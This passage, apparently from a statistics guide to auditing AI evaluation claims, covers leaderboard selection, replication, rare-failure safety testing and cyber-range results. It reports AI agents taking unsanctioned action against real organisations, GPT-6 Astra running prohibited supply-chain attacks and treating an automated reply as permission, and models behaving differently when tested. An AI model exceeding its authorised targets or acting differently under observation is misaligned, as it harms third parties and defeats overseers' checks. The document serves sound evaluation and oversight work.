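$$\text{expected gain on retest} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2} \times \text{announced gain}$$

With $\tau$ at 1 point and one run of each model, an announced gain of 2 points shrinks to about a third of a point. With ten runs of each model, it would shrink to 0.9 points. An auditor rarely knows $\tau$, but the formula shows why announced gains shrink more when the test is noisy. This effect is called regression to the mean, and it occurs even when developers report their results honestly.

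*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models using votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models. It analysed about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found an undisclosed policy that let a few developers test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

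If all 27 variants had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. In practice, variants differ, so part of the winner's lead is probably real. New votes on the released model, counted separately from the votes that led to its selection, would remove the part due to luck.

Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received much more of the site's data than others, and they tested how much this data could help. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such a gain would show up each time the Arena evaluation was rerun but might disappear on other kinds of questions.

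Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest. The study began after they noticed that users were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. The team accepts that developers have good reasons to test unreleased models privately, but wants the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The organisers committed in December 2024 to showing models at a consistent rate, but the team says disparities continued.

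The effect of selection can be small. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, examined methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. One published method's training settings were chosen by their scores on the final test questions, which should have been kept for the last measurement. Podstawski reconstructed that procedure with simpler models and found that it raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most. The effect was probably small because each setting's score was an average over ten runs, which reduced the chance differences between scores.

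### Reasoning models under a common test

A published gain that shrinks on retest may have been due to luck or to an unfair comparison. Researchers can better tell which if they rerun both the new system and the old one under the same conditions.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated models trained to solve mathematics problems, using one software set-up and settings suited to each model. They averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. Two of the small benchmarks were sets of 30 problems from AIME, an American school competition, so each problem was worth 3.3 percentage points. The table shows some of the average scores.

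| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None (starting point) | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
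| OpenThinker 7B | Worked solutions | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

The Open-RS developers had reported that reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct answers, raised scores by 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. The retest found no significant gain. Based on the published spread of the runs, the 95% intervals for the three Open-RS models' gains on AIME 2024 have upper limits of about 5, 8 and 5 points. The retest therefore contradicts a 10-point gain on those problems, but a 2-point gain is still possible.

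DeepScaleR's gain held up on both the 2024 and 2025 problems. The 2025 problems checked the gain on fresh questions, which more runs of the 2024 problems could not do. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that FastCuRL's improvement did not carry over significantly to 2025, but it still gained 4.7 points there. That is about 2.3 standard errors based on the published spreads, so whether the gain is significant depends on whether one corrects for the number of models tested.

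Training on worked solutions from stronger models produced large gains that held across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also worked well on models that had received little earlier training. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, though the original developer's fine-tuned version scored 82.9%. The re-evaluation thus confirmed some published gains but not others, and the method that had attracted the most excitement did worst.

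### Baselines that were too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the starting model's reported score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official figures and with standardised evaluations such as Hochlehnert's. In most of the papers, the starting scores were so far below the other figures that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model.

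One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a model gained 21.4 points on MATH500 even when the rewards were random. It put the model's starting score at about 49%, but Hochlehnert's team measured 64.3%, so about 15 of the 21.4 points might come from the low starting score. The training may have taught the model to use the expected answer format, which a better prompt could also have done.

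However, a better test set-up might also raise the trained model's score, so subtracting 15 points does not give the true gain. To find it, an outsider would have to run both models in the same set-up. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score, which would make this check possible.

The problem also occurs outside language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods performed.

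An old method can also perform better than the published comparison suggests. Podstawski took a low-compute method that uses no language model and tuned it for 50 trials on each of 24 published tasks. On 15 tasks, it beat the best language-model result or came within 3 points of it. Many of the gains were still real, since the language-model results were significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where the published data allowed a test.

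### Small gains across many changes

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 modified versions of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, with a standard one on twelve benchmarks. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch, using the same data and settings. Three training runs of the standard design gave average scores with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

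Six changes beat the standard design by more than two standard deviations, but only two gains, of 0.9 and 0.7 points, remained significant after a correction for 19 comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, the design with the smaller gain failed during training in all three attempts. The other trained successfully and kept its advantage.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the two surviving changes are less clearly separated from the other four than the p-values suggest. The shared settings may also have suited some designs better than others. Still, the study shows that few improvements of under a point stand out once researchers measure the variation between training runs.

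A useful control is to test an unchanged model against itself. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly evaluated one model without training it further. In one comparison, they took 25 competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and gave it another 128 attempts. It solved seven of them at least once. If a researcher had trained the model in between, they might have credited the training with this improvement.

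All seven were single successes, so requiring two successes seemed to fix the error. But across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of such problems as new abilities. Xu and colleagues had nearly accepted the rule because it worked on the one comparison that led them to it. An auditor in the worked case can use the same control by splitting the old model's runs into two groups and calculating the "gain" of one over the other.

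Large effects are much easier to replicate. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes preregistered studies of how the software around small language models changes their scores. Preregistered means that researchers fixed the hypotheses and analysis beforehand. For three of the first study's hypotheses, 30 of 31 results replicated and one was inconclusive. In the second study, all 13 results replicated. Some of the gains in the first study ranged from 6 to 40 points, and a high replication rate for effects of that size is little evidence of whether 2-point gains would replicate.

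### Definitions of a successful replication

Whether an audit replicates the developer's result depends on how replication is defined. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 psychology experiments and applied several definitions. Under the most familiar one, which requires a significant effect in the original direction, 36% replicated. Under another, which requires the original estimate to fall within the replication's 95% confidence interval, 47% did.

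The first definition's main weakness is that it depends on the power of the replication. In the worked case, an audit with 42% power would fail to replicate a 2-point gain 58% of the time even if the developer were exactly right. The second definition has the opposite weakness, because a noisy replication has an interval wide enough to include almost any claimed gain. An audit that measured no gain would have an interval from −2.2 to 2.2 points and would count as a success because that interval includes the announced 2 points.

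In *Small Telescopes*, Simonsohn (2015) asks whether the original study was large enough to detect the true effect. If an astronomer claims to have seen a planet with a small telescope, and a larger telescope shows nothing, the planet may still exist, but the small telescope could not have detected it. Simonsohn calculates the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication shows that the true effect is smaller, the original study was too small to provide good evidence.

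The developer's test in the worked case, with one run of each model, had 33% power for a gain of about 3.3 points. Suppose an auditor uses fresh tasks and ten runs each. The definitions then give these results:

| Definition | Result that counts as success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Significant gain in the same direction | At least 2.2 points | Often rejects real gains if power is low |
| Original gain inside the audit's 95% interval | −0.2 to 4.2 points | Accepts almost anything if the audit is noisy |
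| Small telescopes | At least 1.4 points | Judges the original test rather than the claim |

If the auditor measures 1.5 points, the result is a failure under the first definition and a success under the other two. If the auditor measures 1.2, the result counts against the developer's test under the small-telescopes approach, although the true gain may well be the 2 points announced. That criticism would be fair, since the developer's test had only 15% power to detect a gain of that size. But a customer who wants to know whether the model is better still needs the estimate and its interval. The 33% threshold is also a convention, and a different threshold would move the limit.

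*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested how AI agents choose between options from noisy measurements. One prompt led a DeepSeek model to better final choices than another, by 0.070 on a scale where typical choices scored about 7.7. This was the only comparison of its kind to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers repeated it on 120 new random seeds, with three verdicts defined in advance. A significant positive difference would count as a replication, a positive but non-significant one as "direction holds", and zero or less as a failure.

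The difference fell to 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.052, so the official verdict was that the direction held. That is a lenient standard, because half of all replications would meet it if there were no true difference. The interval is more informative, because it excludes both the original 0.070 and 0.060, the smallest effect the study was designed to detect.

The better prompt averaged 7.736 both times, while the other rose from 7.664 to 7.728, so most of the original gain seems to have come from an unluckily low first score for the comparison prompt. This is a reason for auditors to rerun the old model as carefully as the new one.

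### Handling two conflicting audits

Suppose auditor A measures a gain of 3.1 points and auditor B measures 0.6, each with fresh tasks and a standard error of 1.14. Only A's result confirms that there is some gain. The auditors should first compare their set-ups, since more statistics will not fix a mismatch. Hochlehnert's team saw one model's score on AIME 2024 vary by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Podstawski found two papers that reported results 12.5 points apart for one method on the same data, without enough documentation to explain the gap. Even a careful replication may leave a small discrepancy. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) could not exactly reproduce an earlier detector's scores, and gives as possible reasons details such as how the original team divided the data and when it stopped training.

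If the set-ups match, the auditors should test the difference between their results:

$$z = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two measured gains. Their difference of 2.5 points has a standard error of 1.6, so $z$ is 1.5 (p = 0.12). The two results therefore do not differ significantly, even though only one audit found a significant gain.

The conclusion changes if both audits used the same tasks, because question-sampling variation then cancels out of the difference between their gains. The standard error of that difference falls to about 0.9 points, so a gap of 2.5 points would be nearly three standard errors, and the auditors should look harder for a mismatch between their set-ups. But a non-significant difference does not prove that the set-ups match. If each audit used fresh tasks, a mismatch that moved one audit's gain by 2 points would produce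 a significant difference less than a quarter of the time.

When comparing two sets of runs, auditors should use standard errors rather than the range between the best and worst runs. Grynets's team uses a cautious rule, under which a difference is reported only if it exceeds the sum of the two ranges. Their simulation shows that adding runs makes this rule less sensitive because it widens the ranges. With ten runs each, the rule needs a true difference of 7.2 standard deviations for 80% power, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary significance test. For typical coding agents, those differences are about 11 points and 2 points. The team therefore also uses a significance test to mark some smaller differences as "suggestive".

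Once the auditors have found no mismatch, they can pool the results, giving more weight to the more precise audit:

$$g_{pooled} = \frac{g_1/SE_1^2 + g_2/SE_2^2}{1/SE_1^2 + 1/SE_2^2}$$

With equal standard errors, this is the simple average, 1.85 points. Its standard error is 0.81, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.4 points. The pooled data are enough to confirm some gain, but not a gain of at least 2 points, or even at least 1.

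Counting the auditors' verdicts would discard most of the information in their measurements. If three auditors each had a 42% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain, a majority vote would confirm it only 38% of the time, less often than one auditor alone. Pooling their measurements would raise the chance of detecting it to 86%.

The pool has to include every audit, published or not. A developer who commissioned ten audits of a nonexistent gain would have a 22% chance of at least one confirmation, and could publish only that one. If auditors publicly register each audit before it starts, outsiders can ask about any whose results don't appear. The pool should exclude the developer's own announced result, since the developer may have announced it only because it was good.

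If the pooled result is still inconclusive, the auditors can plan a larger check around the smallest gain that would affect someone's decision, rather than around A's 3.1 points. For a 2-point gain, the earlier plan of 1,280 tasks with ten runs of each model would be enough. A 1-point gain would take about 5,100 tasks, or 102,000 attempts. The auditors could add new tasks to the existing 1,000, but that would be a second look at the data and would need the stricter thresholds for repeated testing. A separate check avoids this problem, and the two auditors can agree on one set-up and decision rule before it begins. A customer choosing between two models at the same price may reasonably decide that a larger check isn't worth the cost.

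## Safety evaluations with rare failures and small trials

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs a reliable answer more than a customer who wants to know whether a 2-point gain in coding is real, and the statistics are harder. Safety claims are usually about failures, such as a model helping with a crime or attacking a computer it was told to leave alone. These failures can be so rare that an auditor sees none in hundreds of trials, and the auditor may get only ten trials if each one takes days or needs human volunteers.

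Suppose a developer claims that its new model complies with 0.5% of harmful requests, down from 1% for the old one. In a test of 500 requests, the old model would comply with about five on average, and the new one with two or three. Even if the claim is true, the new model will comply with at least as many requests as the old one in nearly a quarter of such tests.

### What a clean record can rule out

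If a model passes every trial, the usual standard error is zero and therefore useless, as in the earlier case of 20 right answers out of 20. The auditor can ask instead which failure rates would make a clean record surprising. If the model fails each trial independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

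$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When an evaluation finds no failures in $n$ independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about $3/n$. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. No failures in 300 trials therefore rules out only rates above about 1% at that confidence level, and the true rate may be zero or 0.9%.

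The 95% here covers only the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval puts the upper limit at about 3.7 divided by $n$, or 1.2% for 300 trials. A few failures raise the limit quickly:

| Failures seen | Upper limit after 300 trials | Trials needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 470 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 770 |

A test that allows no failures will often fail models that are well below the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, a model would need a true rate of about 0.07%. A developer who expects a rate near 0.5% should agree on a larger test that allows some failures. With 2,000 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, a model at 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time, and a model at 1% would pass about 4% of the time.

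The rule also assumes that the trials are a fresh sample. If the developer sees a failure, trains the model to avoid it and repeats the same 300 requests, a clean record is weak evidence about other requests. Even fresh trials support a limit only for situations like those in the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about anything outside the test's specific settings.

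### Confirming that failures have become rarer

To compare two failure rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with 80% power at the usual 5% level, each model needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, that is about 4,700 trials per model. The calculation assumes that the two models' failures are unrelated. If both tend to fail on the same requests, a paired comparison needs fewer trials. Wang's rule of thumb would halve the number, though it may not hold for safety failures.

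The number of failures matters more than the number of trials. At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the old model would fail about 47 times in 4,700 trials and the new one about 23 times. Detecting any halving of a rare failure rate takes roughly that many failures, so a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 trials per model to detect, and a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430.

This gives auditors a reason to use harder tests, in which models fail more often. An auditor could compare the two failure rates on requests that have already misled other models. But a model may improve on known tricks without improving elsewhere, so the auditor has to argue separately that if the failure rate halved on hard requests, it also halved on ordinary ones.

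Grading errors also distort results more when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. True failure rates of 1% and 0.5% would then be measured as about 1.9% and 1.4%. More than half of the flags would be false, and the auditor would need about 13,000 trials per model instead of 4,700 to detect the difference. People could remove the false flags with little work, since 4,700 trials of the old model would produce only about 90 flagged answers. Finding the failures the grader missed would be much harder, because there would be only a few among thousands of unflagged answers.

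### A thousand transcripts from twenty scenarios

Safety testers often write a small number of scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 transcripts, 50 from each of 20 scenarios, and the correlation between results from the same scenario is 0.1. The design effect, introduced earlier for questions with a common source, is $1 + 49 \times 0.1$, or 5.9, so the transcripts provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. If none contains a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.8% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.3% it would give for 1,000 independent transcripts.

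Running the same scenarios more times would add little information. At this correlation, 20 scenarios can never provide more information than 200 independent trials, however often the auditor repeats them. Spreading the same 1,000 transcripts over 200 scenarios would provide as much information as about 710 independent trials.

These conversions are rough because 20 scenarios are too few to estimate a correlation well, especially with no failures. In simulations with few groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals based on clustered standard errors missed the true value too often. They use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

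Counting related failures separately can make a failure rate misleading. In July 2026, AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI identified 19 cases in 122 runs, but they came from only ten runs, and mostly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Counting cases gives a failure rate of 16% and counting affected runs gives 8%, but even 8% overstates how many separate failures there were.

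The comparison between models has the same weakness. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which was involved in 43 runs, and one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in 35. If the runs were independent, this difference would be statistically significant (p about 0.02). But connected runs may together provide little more evidence than a single observation, so the p-value greatly overstates the evidence.

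### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

AISI also measures how well models can attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

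Chance could easily explain the doubling of the success rate. By Fisher's exact test, there is a 37% chance that randomly dividing the nine successes in 20 attempts between the two checkpoints would give a split at least as uneven as three and six. The 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the later one. The difference would have been significant only if the later checkpoint had finished at least nine of its ten attempts. To detect a true rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

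The later checkpoint also did better on a second range, a simulated industrial system called Cooling Tower. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint could not complete it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, that difference alone has a p-value of 0.21. Together, the results from the two ranges make a real improvement more likely, but they don't establish its size.

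Counts this small are also a poor basis for ranking models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, from AISI's later report. That one additional success was enough to bring GPT-5.5 level with the first Mythos Preview checkpoint.

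Ten attempts can still show that the model is able to finish the range, since one genuine success is enough to prove it. No number of failures would prove that it can't, and a failure here may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still improving at that limit.

An auditor can also get more information from each attempt by measuring partial progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Such averages can separate models that would both score zero on full completion. However, the steps within an attempt are related, because a model that gets stuck at step 10 never reaches step 11, so the sample size is still ten attempts, not 320 steps.

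A small trial is enough to detect a very large true difference. In December 2026, AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a hardened range with no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that were not interrupted, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had been run only twice and failed both times, the difference from 12 successes out of 12 would be significant (p about 0.01). However, the perfect record gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, since 12 successes rule out only rates below 78%.

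The larger uncertainty comes from a faulty router setting. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the setting let the models make their connections appear internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore strong evidence about attackers who already have some access, but more runs with the same setting would not have shown what the models can do from outside.

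According to the same article, such trials stay small because runs are slow and expensive. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and a successful run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 each, the 4,700 runs needed to confirm a fall from 1% to 0.5% would cost about $790,000 for one model.

### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite orders

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models attack targets that their instructions prohibit. It covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other programs depend on. The test ran in a simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5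 in none.

The article gives percentages but not the number of runs, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.006, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if Astra attacked in 7 of 24 runs and Sol in 1 of 16, the percentages would be the same and the p-value would be 0.11. The evidence would be weaker still if the runs came from a few shared scenarios.

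The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 is much less certain. Sol had three attacks in 48 runs and GPT-5.5 had none in 48, a difference with a p-value of 0.24. By the rule of three, GPT-5.5's true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company based the test on an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and checked whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol went beyond them in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the less favourable independent findings, which OpenAI included in its longer system card.

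Luck is unlikely to explain such a reversal unless both tests were tiny. More likely, the tests measured different behaviour. Astra may have learned to stop when a task is impossible but still be more willing, or simply more able, to complete a long attack. An auditor therefore cannot check a claim that a model "exceeds its authority less often" unless the claim specifies the kind of action, the situations and the instructions.

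Instructions clearly affect the attack rate. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. The rate also depends on how graders define an authorised attack. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. An auditor who counted the resulting attacks as authorised would report a lower rate from the same transcripts.

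AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, running more trials does not remove the resulting error. AISI also warns that tests based on past incidents can miss new kinds of failure. Even over thousands of trials, a failure rate of 0% on such a test puts an upper limit only on the rate of failures that its designers thought to look for.

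### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Some safety questions are about what a model helps people do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models with their safety filters off. They worked with harmless materials and without staff guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

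The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

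The team planned the trial using pilot simulations, which suggested completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. But the internet group's actual completion rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had about 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds and only 36% to detect a doubling, so it could easily have missed a doubling. For 80% power, the models would have had to raise the completion rate to roughly 20%, about three times as high. Hong and colleagues themselves call the trial underpowered.

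It therefore does not show that language models give no help. If the models really have no effect, a trial would need about 400 people per group at these completion rates to rule out a doubling. An easier sequence or a longer trial would reduce that number by producing more completions per participant.

The team also analyzed the tasks separately. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% in the other group (p = 0.059). A Bayesian model that combined all the tasks estimated that assistance makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%.

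This estimate is more informative than the count of nine completions, but the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also depends on how similar the tasks are, because the statistical model estimates the effect for a typical task from only five tasks. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but many of those steps follow one another and involve the same people, so an early lead can carry through the rest of a task.

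The trial is reasonable evidence of modest help from mid-2025 models and fairly good evidence against a very large effect on ordinary beginners. It is much weaker evidence about today's models or more skilled users. Hong and colleagues warn against using its result as a worst-case estimate.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

A developer could truthfully say the biology trial found "no significant increase" in what beginners can do, but a trial with ten people would almost certainly have had the same result. If a model counts as safe until someone proves it dangerous, the developer benefits from small and noisy tests.

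If a model passes unless tests show that it is unsafe, the developer has an incentive to run few trials. Requiring the developer to show that the risk is below a stated limit reverses that incentive. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and a model completes 100 trials without a failure. The model passes under the first rule. Under the second, the developer has to pay for more trials, because the 95% confidence interval still includes failure rates of up to about 3%. The second rule seems better for serious harms, because the developer controls access to the model, can best afford the tests and profits from the release. To compare a new model with an older one under this rule, the developer would use a non-inferiority test to show that the new model is not meaningfully worse.

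Safety claims need stronger evidence than coding gains because a false confirmation may let a model cause irreversible harm, rather than waste a customer's money. If falsely confirming safety is 99 times as bad as failing to confirm a true claim, the earlier formula requires a 99% probability that the claim is true. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 460 trials with no failures, instead of the 300 needed for 95% confidence.

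Missed confirmations also do harm. For example, holding back a model that finds security flaws keeps it from people who want to repair them. A developer can never prove that a model is safe in every situation, so requiring that proof would prevent any release. The people who bear the risk, or a regulator acting for them, have to say what failure rate they would accept. A rate that sounds small can still mean many failures. A model that handles 10 million requests a day and fails on 0.01% of them fails 1,000 times a day.

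AISI has worked on a more formal version of this approach called a safety case, which it defines as an organised argument that a system is safe in one specified setting, during either training or deployment. The developer can combine test results with other evidence, such as monitoring that would stop any attack the model attempted. This matters when the acceptable failure rate is too low to test directly. For example, verifying a limit of one failure in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

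OpenAI put the burden of proof on showing that Astra was safe in August 2026, when early tests showed large advances in its hacking ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" capability, the most dangerous level in its safety framework. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had reached that level, although *Path to Astra* later concluded that it had.

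If the data neither confirm nor rule out a danger, the verdict is inconclusive, and the auditor shouldn't report the model as dangerous just to be careful. The rule on the burden of proof determines what happens next, such as a delay, tighter limits on access or a larger test.

### Thresholds inside the error bar

Developers also judge their models against thresholds that nobody can measure precisely. Anthropic, for example, found no sustained twofold speed-up of its research from AI. This can mean that the speed-up is clearly below twofold, or only that the evidence does not show it to be above twofold. The difference matters because poor measurements can easily lead to the second finding.

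A speed-up compares how fast research went with how fast it would have gone without AI. Nobody can observe the second speed, so an auditor can only estimate the speed-up. Suppose these estimates are typically off by about 20%. With a guard band around two that keeps the risk of error to 5%, the auditor can confirm that the speed-up is below two only if the estimate is 1.4 or less, and above two only if it is 2.8 or more. With an estimate of 1.7, the auditor could report that no twofold speed-up was found, but not that the speed-up is below two.

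Requiring a "sustained" speed-up makes a negative finding more likely. Suppose the true speed-up is 2.2 and the rule requires estimates above two in three successive quarters. Each estimate has a 68% chance of exceeding two, but if their errors are independent, all three will do so only 32% of the time. The average of the three estimates would exceed two 80% of the time. But if the true speed-up were 1.8, the average would wrongly exceed two 18% of the time, compared with 3% for all three estimates.

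If the threshold is meant to trigger precautions, missing a real crossing is probably worse than a false alarm. The developer could therefore act once it can no longer rule out a twofold speed-up, which in this example happens when the estimate exceeds 1.4. Some precautions would then start too early, but better measurement would let the developer move the trigger closer to two.

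## Verification schemes in use and what their certificates state

Several organisations already run schemes that check measured results about AI systems and publish them in a fixed format. Two of these schemes measure how long it takes to train a model to a set standard. Gains of 1% are common in both, so they show how small gains are approved in practice. Schemes with more legal or political weight mostly have looser statistical rules, or none.

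### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 or less on a fixed set of web text, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The 16 records from the 26th to the 41st, all set from July to October 2025, reduced the time by an average of only 1.3% each, and one took just 0.3 seconds off a run of 2.8 minutes.

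The loss varies from run to run, so a program whose true average is slightly too high will sometimes finish below the limit. The contest rules, which Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) publish in *Modded-NanoGPT*, deal with this directly. As they stood in October 2025, contributors had to supply enough run logs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss was no higher than 3.28. One way to do this is a one-sided t-test:

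$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar{L}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over $n$ runs and $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $s$ were 0.0015 (an invented figure), the average would have to be 3.2787 or lower to pass with ten runs, and 3.2794 or lower with 40. The rule works like a guard band that narrows as the contributor adds runs, so a contributor who does more runs can pass with a smaller margin.

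The rules include a significance test for the loss but not for the speed-up, which is reported as the record. Timing probably varies less than loss, because every run of a program does nearly the same work, but other conditions can change it by more than the smallest gains. When the organisers re-timed the 21st record with a newer version of PyTorch, the software it runs on, its time rose by one second, more than three times the smallest gain above.

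Contributors who change only how efficiently the computers run, not the learning method, are exempt from testing the loss, since in theory it should stay the same. A copy of the rules from February 2025, kept by Ecosyste.ms, has the significance test but no exemption. Records 22 to 25 all relied on the exemption. The holder of record 24 then ran the statistics anyway and found that records 23 and 24 had an average loss of 3.281, just over the limit. Records 22 and 25 were very likely over the limit too.

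Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, thinks he probably caused the fault himself by changing some number-rounding constants while re-timing record 21. He let all four records stand because their holders were probably not to blame and undoing his change would probably fix them. The decision was humane and he published his reasons, but the four records were invalid under the written rules. The exemption had also saved little work. With the same invented standard deviation, about 25 runs, or about 75 minutes of training, would have given an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 0.001 at the 1% level.

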